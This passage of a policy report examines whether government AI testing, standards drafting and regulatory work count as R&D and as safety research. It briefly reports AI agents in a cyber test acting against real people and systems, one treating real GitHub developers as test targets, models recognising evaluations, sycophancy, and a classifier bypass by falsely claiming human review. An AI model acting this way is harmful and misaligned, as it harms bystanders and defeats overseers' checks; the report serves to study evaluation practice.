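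Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs during four days of trials in mid-November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every time, which was evidence that the range was not simply easy.

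Starting a run and recording whether the model got in requires no original idea, so this step alone would fail the creativity criterion. But the OECD counts data collection as R&D when it is an integral part of a research project, such as recording detector readings in a particle physics experiment. The first runs on Zero Energy tested the range as well as the models, so they belong to the project that built the range.

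The trials were also cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 in model usage, so all 12 probably cost around $2,000. That excludes the staff who supervised the runs, but it is still very little compared with the cost of five months of specialist labour. Even if a strict statistician excluded the trials, most of the cost of this first evaluation would still count as R&D.

The results then needed interpreting, because a perfect score in a simulation doesn't mean that a model could break into any company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Working out what this behaviour means outside the simulation is research.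 AISI also concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. That is closer to routine work, because it compares a result with an existing threshold.

Finally, AISI reported its findings. The OECD counts preparing the original report of research findings as R&D but excludes policy advice. The technical report on Zero Energy would therefore count, but a ministerial briefing on the same results would not, even if the same person wrote both.

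### An established test on a new model

AISI expects to test models from other companies. If it runs Zero Energy unchanged on them, most of the steps that made the first evaluation count as research will already be done.

Government testers often do this kind of work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps and about 20 machines, on a series of models, averaging ten runs each with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to finish it. For Mythos Preview, AISI also used a standing set of capture-the-flag tasks that lets it compare models going back to November 2022.

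Supporters of counting these runs as research can argue that nobody knows the results beforehand, because a model's design doesn't reveal what it can do. They can also cite the OECD's medical example, in which ordinary blood tests become research when the patients are taking a new drug. A new model is arguably more like a new drug than like a patient, since millions of people may use it and its effects are largely unknown. Drug trials before approval count as R&D even though they follow an established pattern.

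The result of a routine blood test is also unknown in advance, but the OECD does not count the test as research. It also excludes standard benchmarking and projects in which social scientists apply established methods to a particular problem. In one OECD example, an analyst uses a regular labour-force survey to find trends in long-term unemployment. The survey work does not count because it would have happened anyway and uses an existing method. A standing set of hacking tasks for testing AI models looks very similar to that survey. The convention for drug trials does not extend to software.

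The case for calling the runs themselves routine is stronger. The drug comparison works only when the testers have a question about the new model that their usual score doesn't answer. If they only want to place the model on an existing chart, they are doing routine testing, as a medical laboratory does every day.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seems close to routine checking. It compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The benchmark already existed, so the model was the main new element.

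Analysing test scores can be research even if the test runs were routine. AISI used scores from The Last Ones to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which is a question about the whole industry rather than a check on one product. It found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than another closed model released seven months before it.

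The OECD also excludes general-purpose data collection from R&D, even if researchers later use the data. Suppose AISI spends four weeks checking new models before release, and an analyst then spends a week using the scores to estimate the lag. Only the analyst's week would count as R&D. If AISI had ordered the same runs specifically to study the lag, all five weeks would count. The testing would be identical in both cases, so a timesheet that records only "testing" could not show whether the work was R&D.

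### How a test becomes routine

The OECD expects work to change category as it matures. In its example of a new fighter bomber, much of the flight testing needed to combine the aircraft with air defence systems for the first time is experimental development. Once the combined system works, operational trials of a small production batch are not R&D. But if those trials reveal a problem that needs new experiments, the experiments count as "feedback R&D".

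An AI test can also move from research to routine checking and back. The first models to attempt a new range help show whether it works, while later ones are only scored. If a model then finds an unintended shortcut, or behaves in a way that makes its score meaningless, redesigning the range is research again.

OpenAI's safeguard testing shows how quickly a discovery can become a routine check. Finding a new type of "jailbreak", an input that gets a model to do something it should refuse, may take ingenuity. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression tests, which repeat old tests on a new version to make sure that jailbreaks found in earlier periods no longer work. Repeating these tests for each release is routine, although someone had to discover each jailbreak first.

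Hacking tests have recently become obsolete fairly quickly, which slows the shift from research to routine checking. In July, Constantin (2026) described models becoming too capable for the benchmarks in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, and the new OpenAI models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tried them on it. A body that has to replace its hardest test every few months will spend more on test design than one that can use the same test for a decade, as a food laboratory might.

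Replacing a test is not always research, however. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version was clearly more informative. But if the testers kept the same method and only replaced the flaws, their work was like a teacher writing next year's exam, and the OECD does not count such routine changes as research. There is a stronger case for counting Zero Energy as research, because AISI changed the test's design as well as its contents by leaving out the planted path.

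### Are the methods settled enough to be routine?

A routine medical test is useful because laboratories have already established what it measures, how accurate it is and how to run it. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that testers of advanced AI have not established the same things about their tests, at least for cyber abilities.

One problem is validity, or whether a test measures what its users think it measures. The AI Security Institute said in its April evaluation that ranges without defences would eventually stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It later compared an existing range with a new one by running seven models on both, for a total of 122 runs. Such comparisons are a normal part of developing a measurement method, and this one would count as R&D even though many of the runs looked like ordinary tests.

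That exercise also went wrong in a small number of runs, when the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI had given them internet access because a human attacker would have it. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Setup errors had also led some agents to conclude wrongly that the task could not be solved within the rules.

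An error of that kind can make a model look weaker than it is, while the setup error in Zero Energy made the task easier. Neither error necessarily overturns the main finding, but mistakes in both directions within a few months are a sign that the method is still new.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their surroundings. It could then resume most of the work. Redesigning a test because agents behaved unexpectedly is probably research, but installing standard security controls is not.

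Evaluators also need to compare simulations with real conditions. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes how the Government Cyber Coordination Centre has been exploring the use of frontier models to defend public bodies. Such a trial could help evaluators learn how well their simulated results hold in practice. The OECD would not automatically count it as research, because it excludes "user demonstration", in which people operate a prototype in realistic conditions to inform policy or promote its use.

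Elicitation is also unsettled. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Some of the revision may reflect real acceleration rather than better measurement. But the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit in the April evaluation, and AISI had found that models perform better with more tokens.

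Testers also have to deal with models that can tell they are being tested. A model may act differently if it thinks it is in a simulation, unlike a blood sample, whose cell count stays the same when someone measures it. In the runs that went wrong, one agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website where programmers share code. It still seems to have treated the developers it met there as part of the evaluation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This single episode doesn't show how often models reason this way, but it illustrates why evaluators can't assume that a model will behave the same way in use as in a test. They have no settled way to correct for the difference.

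This supports classifying much of current evaluation work as research, but not all of it, because a routine test is still routine when its error is poorly understood. An institute that runs a doubtful benchmark, publishes the score and moves on to the next model has learned nothing about the benchmark. Its staff would be doing evaluation science if they investigated why the score is doubtful.

### When the results stay secret

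One of the five criteria concerns passing results on, and CAISSI has become the test case for it. On 9 June 2026, when the center was still called CAISI, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting it over national security concerns. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

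Until then, CAISI had published comparisons of leading Chinese and American models and research on security vulnerabilities, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. It has still published a little since the halt. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's report, and it still issues draft guidance for public comment. But in November, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

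The administration has also withheld information about how it tests. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Officials later declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

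Secrecy doesn't stop CAISSI's work from being R&D, because the OECD's criteria allow secret results as long as staff record them for other researchers to use. The center should meet that standard if a colleague there or at another agency could use its files to reproduce an experiment.

The OECD insists that results cannot remain only in the researchers' heads, where they could be lost. This is a practical concern at CAISSI. ABC News reports that the center fired one director within days of hiring him in April, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that other staff have left. Their work still qualifies as research if they left good records, but not if the only full account of an experiment left with the person who ran it, however original the work was. People outside the government cannot tell whether those records exist, so they have to take the classification on trust.

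That is enough for a statistician, but not for someone who wants to know how much a budget has helped the research field. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, arguing that its research helps developers of models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If the center doesn't publish a method, they can't reuse it or find its mistakes, and a university team may spend its grant repeating an experiment the center has already completed. Official figures would then count both experiments as R&D, although the second might add little to what the government already knew.

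Publication can be partial. AISI has described the design and results of Zero Energy without releasing a working copy of the range, and other testers can learn from its decision to leave out a planted path. They can also take account of the setup error, which they could not have done if AISI had released only a score.

Routine work can be more useful to outsiders than secret research. ABC News contrasts AI testing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash tests, whose data the agency shares with the public. Repeating a standard crash test on this year's cars would mostly fall outside R&D, yet any engineer or car buyer can use the results. An original experiment kept in a closed CAISSI file would count fully as R&D, but for now only people with access to the file could learn from it.

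## Is research that measures danger safety research?

Work can meet all of the OECD's criteria for research without being about safety. An original study of how well an AI model hacks could help people make models safer, help companies sell better ones, and help officials understand what a rival country can do.

On the broad view, a study that measures danger is safety research because finding and measuring a risk is part of making AI safe. On the narrow view, only work that makes a system safer counts. The broad view has more support among researchers and is, on balance, more convincing, but even on that view, not every test of a model's abilities is safety research.

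### The broad view

Two international meetings in Singapore produced the fullest statement of the broad view. The first, in April 2025, drew more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff from AI companies, universities and several governments' safety institutes. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), sorts technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which followed a meeting in May 2026, adds society's resilience to failures and misuse as a fourth area and still lists risk assessment first.

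They include assessment mainly because other safety decisions depend on it. Companies and regulators set risk thresholds, levels of danger at which a developer has to act. If a model can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, for example, the developer may have to add safeguards before releasing it. Nobody can apply that rule without a valid test of how much the model helps. Bengio and colleagues point out that these assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

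Both groups limit safety research to technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They exclude research on AI policy.

The consensus gives testing bodies less support than it first appears to. Its assessment priorities are mostly new methods, such as harder cyber tests, ways to test models that recognise when they are being tested, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a company's system. They don't include running existing tests on new models. Some participants also worked for institutes that assess risks, so they had an interest in the answer, although they contributed as individuals. Song and colleagues describe design and control as making a system behave as desired, and assessment as checking whether it does. Someone who holds the narrow view could accept that description and count only design and control as safety research.

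It would be hard to separate measurement from remedy inside a real institute. The AI Security Institute's research question on alignment, for example, is how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve this.

### The narrow view

The best argument for the narrow view is that measuring a danger doesn't reduce it unless someone acts on the result. Suppose AISI finds that a model can break into a company's network, and the developer releases the model unchanged. The government has learned something, but the model is as dangerous as it was before the test.

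Bengio and colleagues concede part of this. They want more research on how to use audit results in decisions, and they think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But that second point applies to new safeguards as much as to new tests, since a safeguard protects no one if no company adopts it. If research doesn't count when its results go unused, the narrow view would also have to exclude much of the research on safeguards.

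A weak test can also do harm by reassuring people. Developers often defend a release with a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often assume that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. Bengio and colleagues say current tests cannot rule out a harmful ability, because a model might behave worse than testers have seen. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic, and the model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. These limits are a good reason to distrust a clean result, but also a reason to pay for better tests.

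The other argument is that testing what models can do helps developers make them more capable. The person who started the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* couldn't see what legislators would do with a score for machine-learning skill, but could easily see how it would help someone building an AI to do machine-learning research. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, would show that developer where the AI needs to improve.

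Respondents said that any government that wants to restrict AI needs thresholds it can measure. Politicians who doubt that AI will matter much might accept a rule that applies only if a future test result proves them wrong. Companies already have private benchmarks, so a public one mainly informs everybody else. One respondent accepted the case for capability benchmarks but thought building them was probably not the most effective safety work.

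The discussion treated tests of bioweapons knowledge differently, because a company has commercial reasons to make its model worse at helping with such weapons. Hacking is a more awkward case because the skill that lets a model attack a network also lets it find flaws for the owner to fix. A developer may therefore want its model to score higher on a test even though a high score would worry a government.

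### When safety scores track ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far safety benchmarks differ from tests of general ability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If B is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the models' scores.

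Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer. They then calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

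| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
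| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safety rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | It lacks knowledge that is useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that is useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and advertise the result as a safety improvement. Truthful answers are still worth having, but a funder who paid for higher scores might mostly be paying for capability.

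The two WMDP results matter most for government testers. More capable models know more that would help an attacker, so they score worse on safety. A test of dangerous knowledge is therefore close to a capability test with the scale reversed. Ren and colleagues did not think WMDP was prone to safetywashing, because making a model more capable does not by itself improve the score.

They also distinguished between using a benchmark as a contest that developers try to win and using it as a diagnosis that can guide policy. Safetywashing is mainly a problem when a benchmark is used as a contest. A government that wants to know how dangerous the latest models are still learns something important if it finds that danger rises with ability. The study is therefore better evidence against developers' safety claims than against AISI's tests of dangerous abilities.

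Its models were from the same generation as Meta's Llama 3 and are long out of date. Later work on AI agents has given mixed results. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely, though capability alone did not ensure safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

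*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. The models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a general-knowledge test. When the same answers were scored only by how many safe records each model recognised as safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. On R-Judge's headline measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

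They also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the second-lowest score of the 18 on graduate-level science questions but the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The AgentHarm score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so the model may have scored well partly because it couldn't do the tasks.

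Many benchmarks also ignore how bad a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. A model that is rude twice in 100 attempts could then score the same as one that twice gives usable instructions for a weapon. An analyst therefore can't assume that money spent on a "safety benchmark" bought knowledge about safety.

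### Have government tests made models safer?

Some government tests have led directly to repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American center, then called CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, but CAISI's staff combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

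AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, or retrained the classifiers that watch for misuse. AISI then attacked the revised safeguards. OpenAI also used jailbreaks that AISI had found to measure whether its monitoring had improved. Because this testing was part of fixing the safeguards, it is hard to exclude from safety research even on the narrow view.

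Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar examples from tests of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

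Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that resulted from this work. The company has already deployed it on conversations with Claude. This project clearly counts as safety research under the narrow view. But adding up only the budgets of AI safety institutes would miss the government's share of the spending, because the NNSA isn't one of those institutes.

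These cases are fairly strong evidence that government testers found particular flaws and that developers then fixed them. The accounts are specific, the fixes came quickly, and AISI agreed that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. The cases are weaker evidence of how much safer the public became. Both accounts came out on the same day in September 2025, and in each the company was describing its own conduct and had reason to present the partnership well. OpenAI had also arranged more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, which might have found some of the same flaws. AISI's testers also had information and access that a real attacker would lack. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (December 2025) reported that AISI had found better safeguards across the industry but could still bypass them in every system it tested.

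There is less evidence that a government test has changed a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks in November 2026 after finding that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Measurement evidently can delay a release, but Johnson mentions no government test among the reasons. The two companies' accounts from 2025 don't describe a government finding that delayed a model either.

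Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that Congress could let the American center, now CAISSI, decide when developers should pause training. Its measurements would then directly affect whether training continues. For now, testers depend on developers' cooperation, and they can't help to repair a model they can't examine. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

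All the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic describe came from attacks on safeguards or products. AISI can give a developer a list of weaknesses to fix after attacking a safeguard, but the next step is less obvious when it measures a raw ability. Its results on Zero Energy, for example, supported OpenAI's own rating of its models' cyber abilities. Such findings may still influence ministers or persuade companies to strengthen their networks, but these effects are harder to trace. Sometimes the clearest change is in the tester's own laboratory. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI tightened its own controls after its agents acted against real people during a cyber test, while a developer promised to investigate.

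The case for counting safeguard tests as safety research is therefore strong on either view, while the case for ability tests depends more on accepting the broad view and on whether someone intends to use the results to reduce a danger.

### Tests done for other ends

Governments also test AI models to compete with other countries. In *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation, Gates and Szakal (2026) set out NIST's 2027 plans for its center. The center would test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess AI progress. The larger budget was also meant to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure American "dominance over foreign competitors". NIST gave a single budget figure for all of this.

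A total for safety research spending could include tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats on the broad view, but only the part of this work that finds or repairs weaknesses in safeguards on the narrow view.

Evaluations of Chinese models are harder to classify. Testing whether a widely available model helps people make weapons is safety research wherever the developer is based, but measuring how far Chinese companies are behind American ones is competitive intelligence, unless officials want to know how soon a dangerous ability will spread.

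Whether tracking AI progress counts as safety research also depends on its purpose. Bengio and colleagues include predicting AI capabilities under risk assessment, because governments need time to prepare for new dangers. The same forecast could help a trade department plan exports, and if that is why the government paid for it, it doesn't belong in a safety total.

Promoting American AI doesn't count as safety research, whether or not measuring danger does. But a project can count even if its sponsor wants more people to use AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that safety research will help people adopt AI with confidence. For example, a study of whether an AI agent is reliable enough for a hospital is about safety, even if its sponsor hopes the hospital will buy the agent.

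One test can serve several of these purposes. The AI Security Institute and CAISI found in their joint assessment that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. A security official could use that result to judge how soon attackers will have better tools, and a trade official could use it to show that America is ahead.

When two projects use the same method, their purposes can determine whether each counts as safety research. Suppose a government team finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over an AI agent. If the team tells the developer, as CAISI did with OpenAI, the agent's users become safer. If it keeps the flaw secret so that the country's spies can use it, the users remain exposed. Both projects could have the same staff, technique and budget, and both might count as R&D.

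Official statistics already separate whether work is research from what it is for. Under the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the Frascati Manual, statisticians use the definition of R&D to decide which spending to count, then classify that spending by socioeconomic objective, such as health or defence. An analyst of AI safety spending could likewise first establish that the work is research, then ask what the government wanted it for.

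Stated purposes are not always reliable, since officials tend to describe a project in whatever terms ministers currently favour. It helps to look at who receives the results and what they can do with them. A report to a developer's security team, or to the people who defend hospitals and power stations, is good evidence of a safety purpose. If a test has both a safety and a competitive purpose, a reasonable rule is to ask whether the government would have paid for it for safety alone. It probably would have paid for a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but probably not for a league table of national champions.

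## Do standards work and regulatory assurance count?

Only part of standards work counts as research, and checking whether companies comply with rules hardly ever does. Working out how to measure something before anyone writes a standard is usually R&D, but drafting the standard, negotiating its wording and promoting it usually are not. Similarly, regulators often pay for research but spend most of their money on other things.

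The OECD generally excludes standardisation from R&D but includes time spent devising better test methods, so the stages of standards work are best considered separately.

### From a measurement problem to a guideline

Jesse Dunietz leads the group on AI standards and guidelines at NIST, the US standards agency. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz divides NIST's contribution into research before standardisation, expert help with developing standards, and help with adopting them. Negotiation in committee is worth treating as a further stage, since it takes a great deal of time and produces agreement.

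NIST's guideline AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The American testing center, then called CAISI, released the first public draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the center's experience evaluating advanced models with American companies and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

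The measurement research is the easiest part to count. The related report AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores, is a good example. Most evaluators simply average the scores, but ExecutiveGov reports that NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly. In a simple model of this kind, the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly is

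1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)),

where a stands for the AI model's ability and b for how easy the question is. Since the analyst treats the questions as a sample, b varies from one to the next. With a = 1, the model has a 73 per cent chance on an average question (b = 0) and a 27 per cent chance on a hard one (b = −2). Fitting the formula to thousands of answers can show whether a benchmark contains too many easy questions, which an average score hides.

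The formula is old, but finding out how well it works on AI benchmarks, and when its result differs from the usual average, should count as R&D. The work is new, its outcome is uncertain, and other people can reproduce it.

NIST does other research that might later support a standard. GovCIO Media describes a project in which NIST researchers tested tools for detecting synthetic content and studied how persuasive deepfakes were. Dunietz called such work the building blocks of standards for future AI systems.

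The center's experience of testing models probably improved the guideline a good deal, but the center had already paid for those tests as part of its evaluations. An analyst who has counted that spending under evaluations shouldn't count it again as a cost of writing the guideline.

The next stage is drafting, which mostly consists of collecting good practice and explaining it clearly. The draft of AI 800-2 has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The drafters asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging, which is a sensible editorial question but not an experiment. A guideline that gathers other people's findings is closer to a textbook than to a research report.

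There are exceptions. NIST based another report, AI 800-4, on practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review, according to its list of the center's updates. A systematic review can reach conclusions that none of the individual studies reached, so there is a fair case for counting it. If a drafter runs a trial because nobody knows which of two practices works better, the trial counts too.

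The public had 60 days to comment on AI 800-2. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University reported results from their studies of how reliable AI agents are. Those studies were research, but Princeton and its funders had paid for them before the consultation closed. NIST paid only for the time its staff spent reading the comments.

### Committees and upkeep

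AI 800-2 is a voluntary guideline, which NIST can publish without a committee's agreement. A formal standard needs that agreement. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST writes an early draft with public input and then hands it to a standards body. The first draft, a set of templates for public documents about AI models and datasets, was open for comment until 16 September 2026. ANSI (2026), which coordinates private standards-setting in the United States, says NIST will submit the final version as a proposal that a standards organisation may develop into a "voluntary consensus standard".

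From then on the work is mostly negotiation. Committee members, many of whom work for the companies concerned, argue about definitions and about what firms should have to do. They may know a lot of science, and a bad compromise can ruin a standard, but they are choosing among existing options. If a technical question comes up and a laboratory runs experiments to settle it, only the experiments count as R&D.

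A standard about testing needn't contain much research on testing either. NIST's other zero draft, on how to test and evaluate AI, will offer a general framework and "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), according to NIST's description of its scope. The drafters want it to fit alongside current and future international standards on AI testing. The framework could help a company that doesn't know where to start, but someone else will have to develop the tests.

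Standards need updating. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition of its guide to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents. NIST's staff reviewed the literature, consulted specialists and did their own research, and they hope other standards will adopt the same vocabulary. Their own research would count as R&D, but revising the glossary would not, nor would the talks and software tools that help companies adopt a finished standard.

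A study of standards can be research about something other than safety. NIST (2026) published a report in January on how to evaluate the impact of developing AI standards. If it offers a new method, it may count as social science. But a funder would learn from it only whether standards are worth developing, not how to make AI safer.

Congress does not divide NIST's money by these stages. According to an April letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), a $1.85 billion appropriation included $55 million for AI "research and measurement science", a heading that seems to cover only the first stage. A March presentation by NIST (2026) grouped the work differently, with research, testing and evaluation together and guidelines and standards in a separate group. An outsider could not work out from either breakdown what drafting cost.

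### The European standards

Standards have a more direct legal role in the European Union. The AI Act, which will take full effect in 2028, "regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose" (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Its requirements for high-risk systems are fairly general, and the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write technical standards that fill in the detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

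The Commission announced the first of these references on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for high-risk AI, meaning how a company organises itself to build and maintain such systems properly. Other industries have used quality management systems for decades. Adapting one to a new law takes skill and a lot of consultation, but it leaves much less room for discovery than, say, writing a standard for measuring whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions.

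A standard's legal force doesn't affect how the work behind it is classified. A measurement study would be R&D whether it was used for a voluntary American guideline or a binding European law. One motive for taking part is plainer in the European case, since a company may send engineers to a committee partly to make sure it can comply cheaply.

In Europe, public money can pay for any of the stages. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation allows the Union to finance preliminary studies, research, laboratory tests, and the development and revision of standards that support its laws. Employers cover much of the cost of negotiation by paying their staff to attend. In the United States, NIST pays for measurement research and early drafts from public funds, and committee members' employers then cover much of the remaining cost.

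This makes comparisons difficult. An analyst who includes NIST's "measurement science" but leaves out European grants because their heading is "standardisation" will understate Europe's research effort. Including everything under both headings overstates research spending, because it counts drafting and meetings. Looking at individual grants would be best, but that requires better information about who does what. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these organisations develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

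### The EU AI Office

Regulatory assurance is easiest to recognise by its purpose, which is to determine whether a company complies. An assessor can stop once that is clear, while a researcher with the same test result might go on to ask why the system failed or whether the test measures the right thing.

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, does both kinds of work, though not in equal amounts. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether the developer is complying, if the documents the developer has supplied are not enough. The second is to investigate "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A compliance evaluation is regulatory assurance almost by definition. A systemic risk investigation could be research if nobody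 yet knew how to measure the risk, or a routine check if the office ran an existing test.

Much of the office's recent activity falls outside R&D on either ground. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At a meeting on 16 November, the office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on enforcement and presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Questioning companies about incidents is ordinary supervision, and the review is monitoring in support of policy, which the OECD excludes from R&D.

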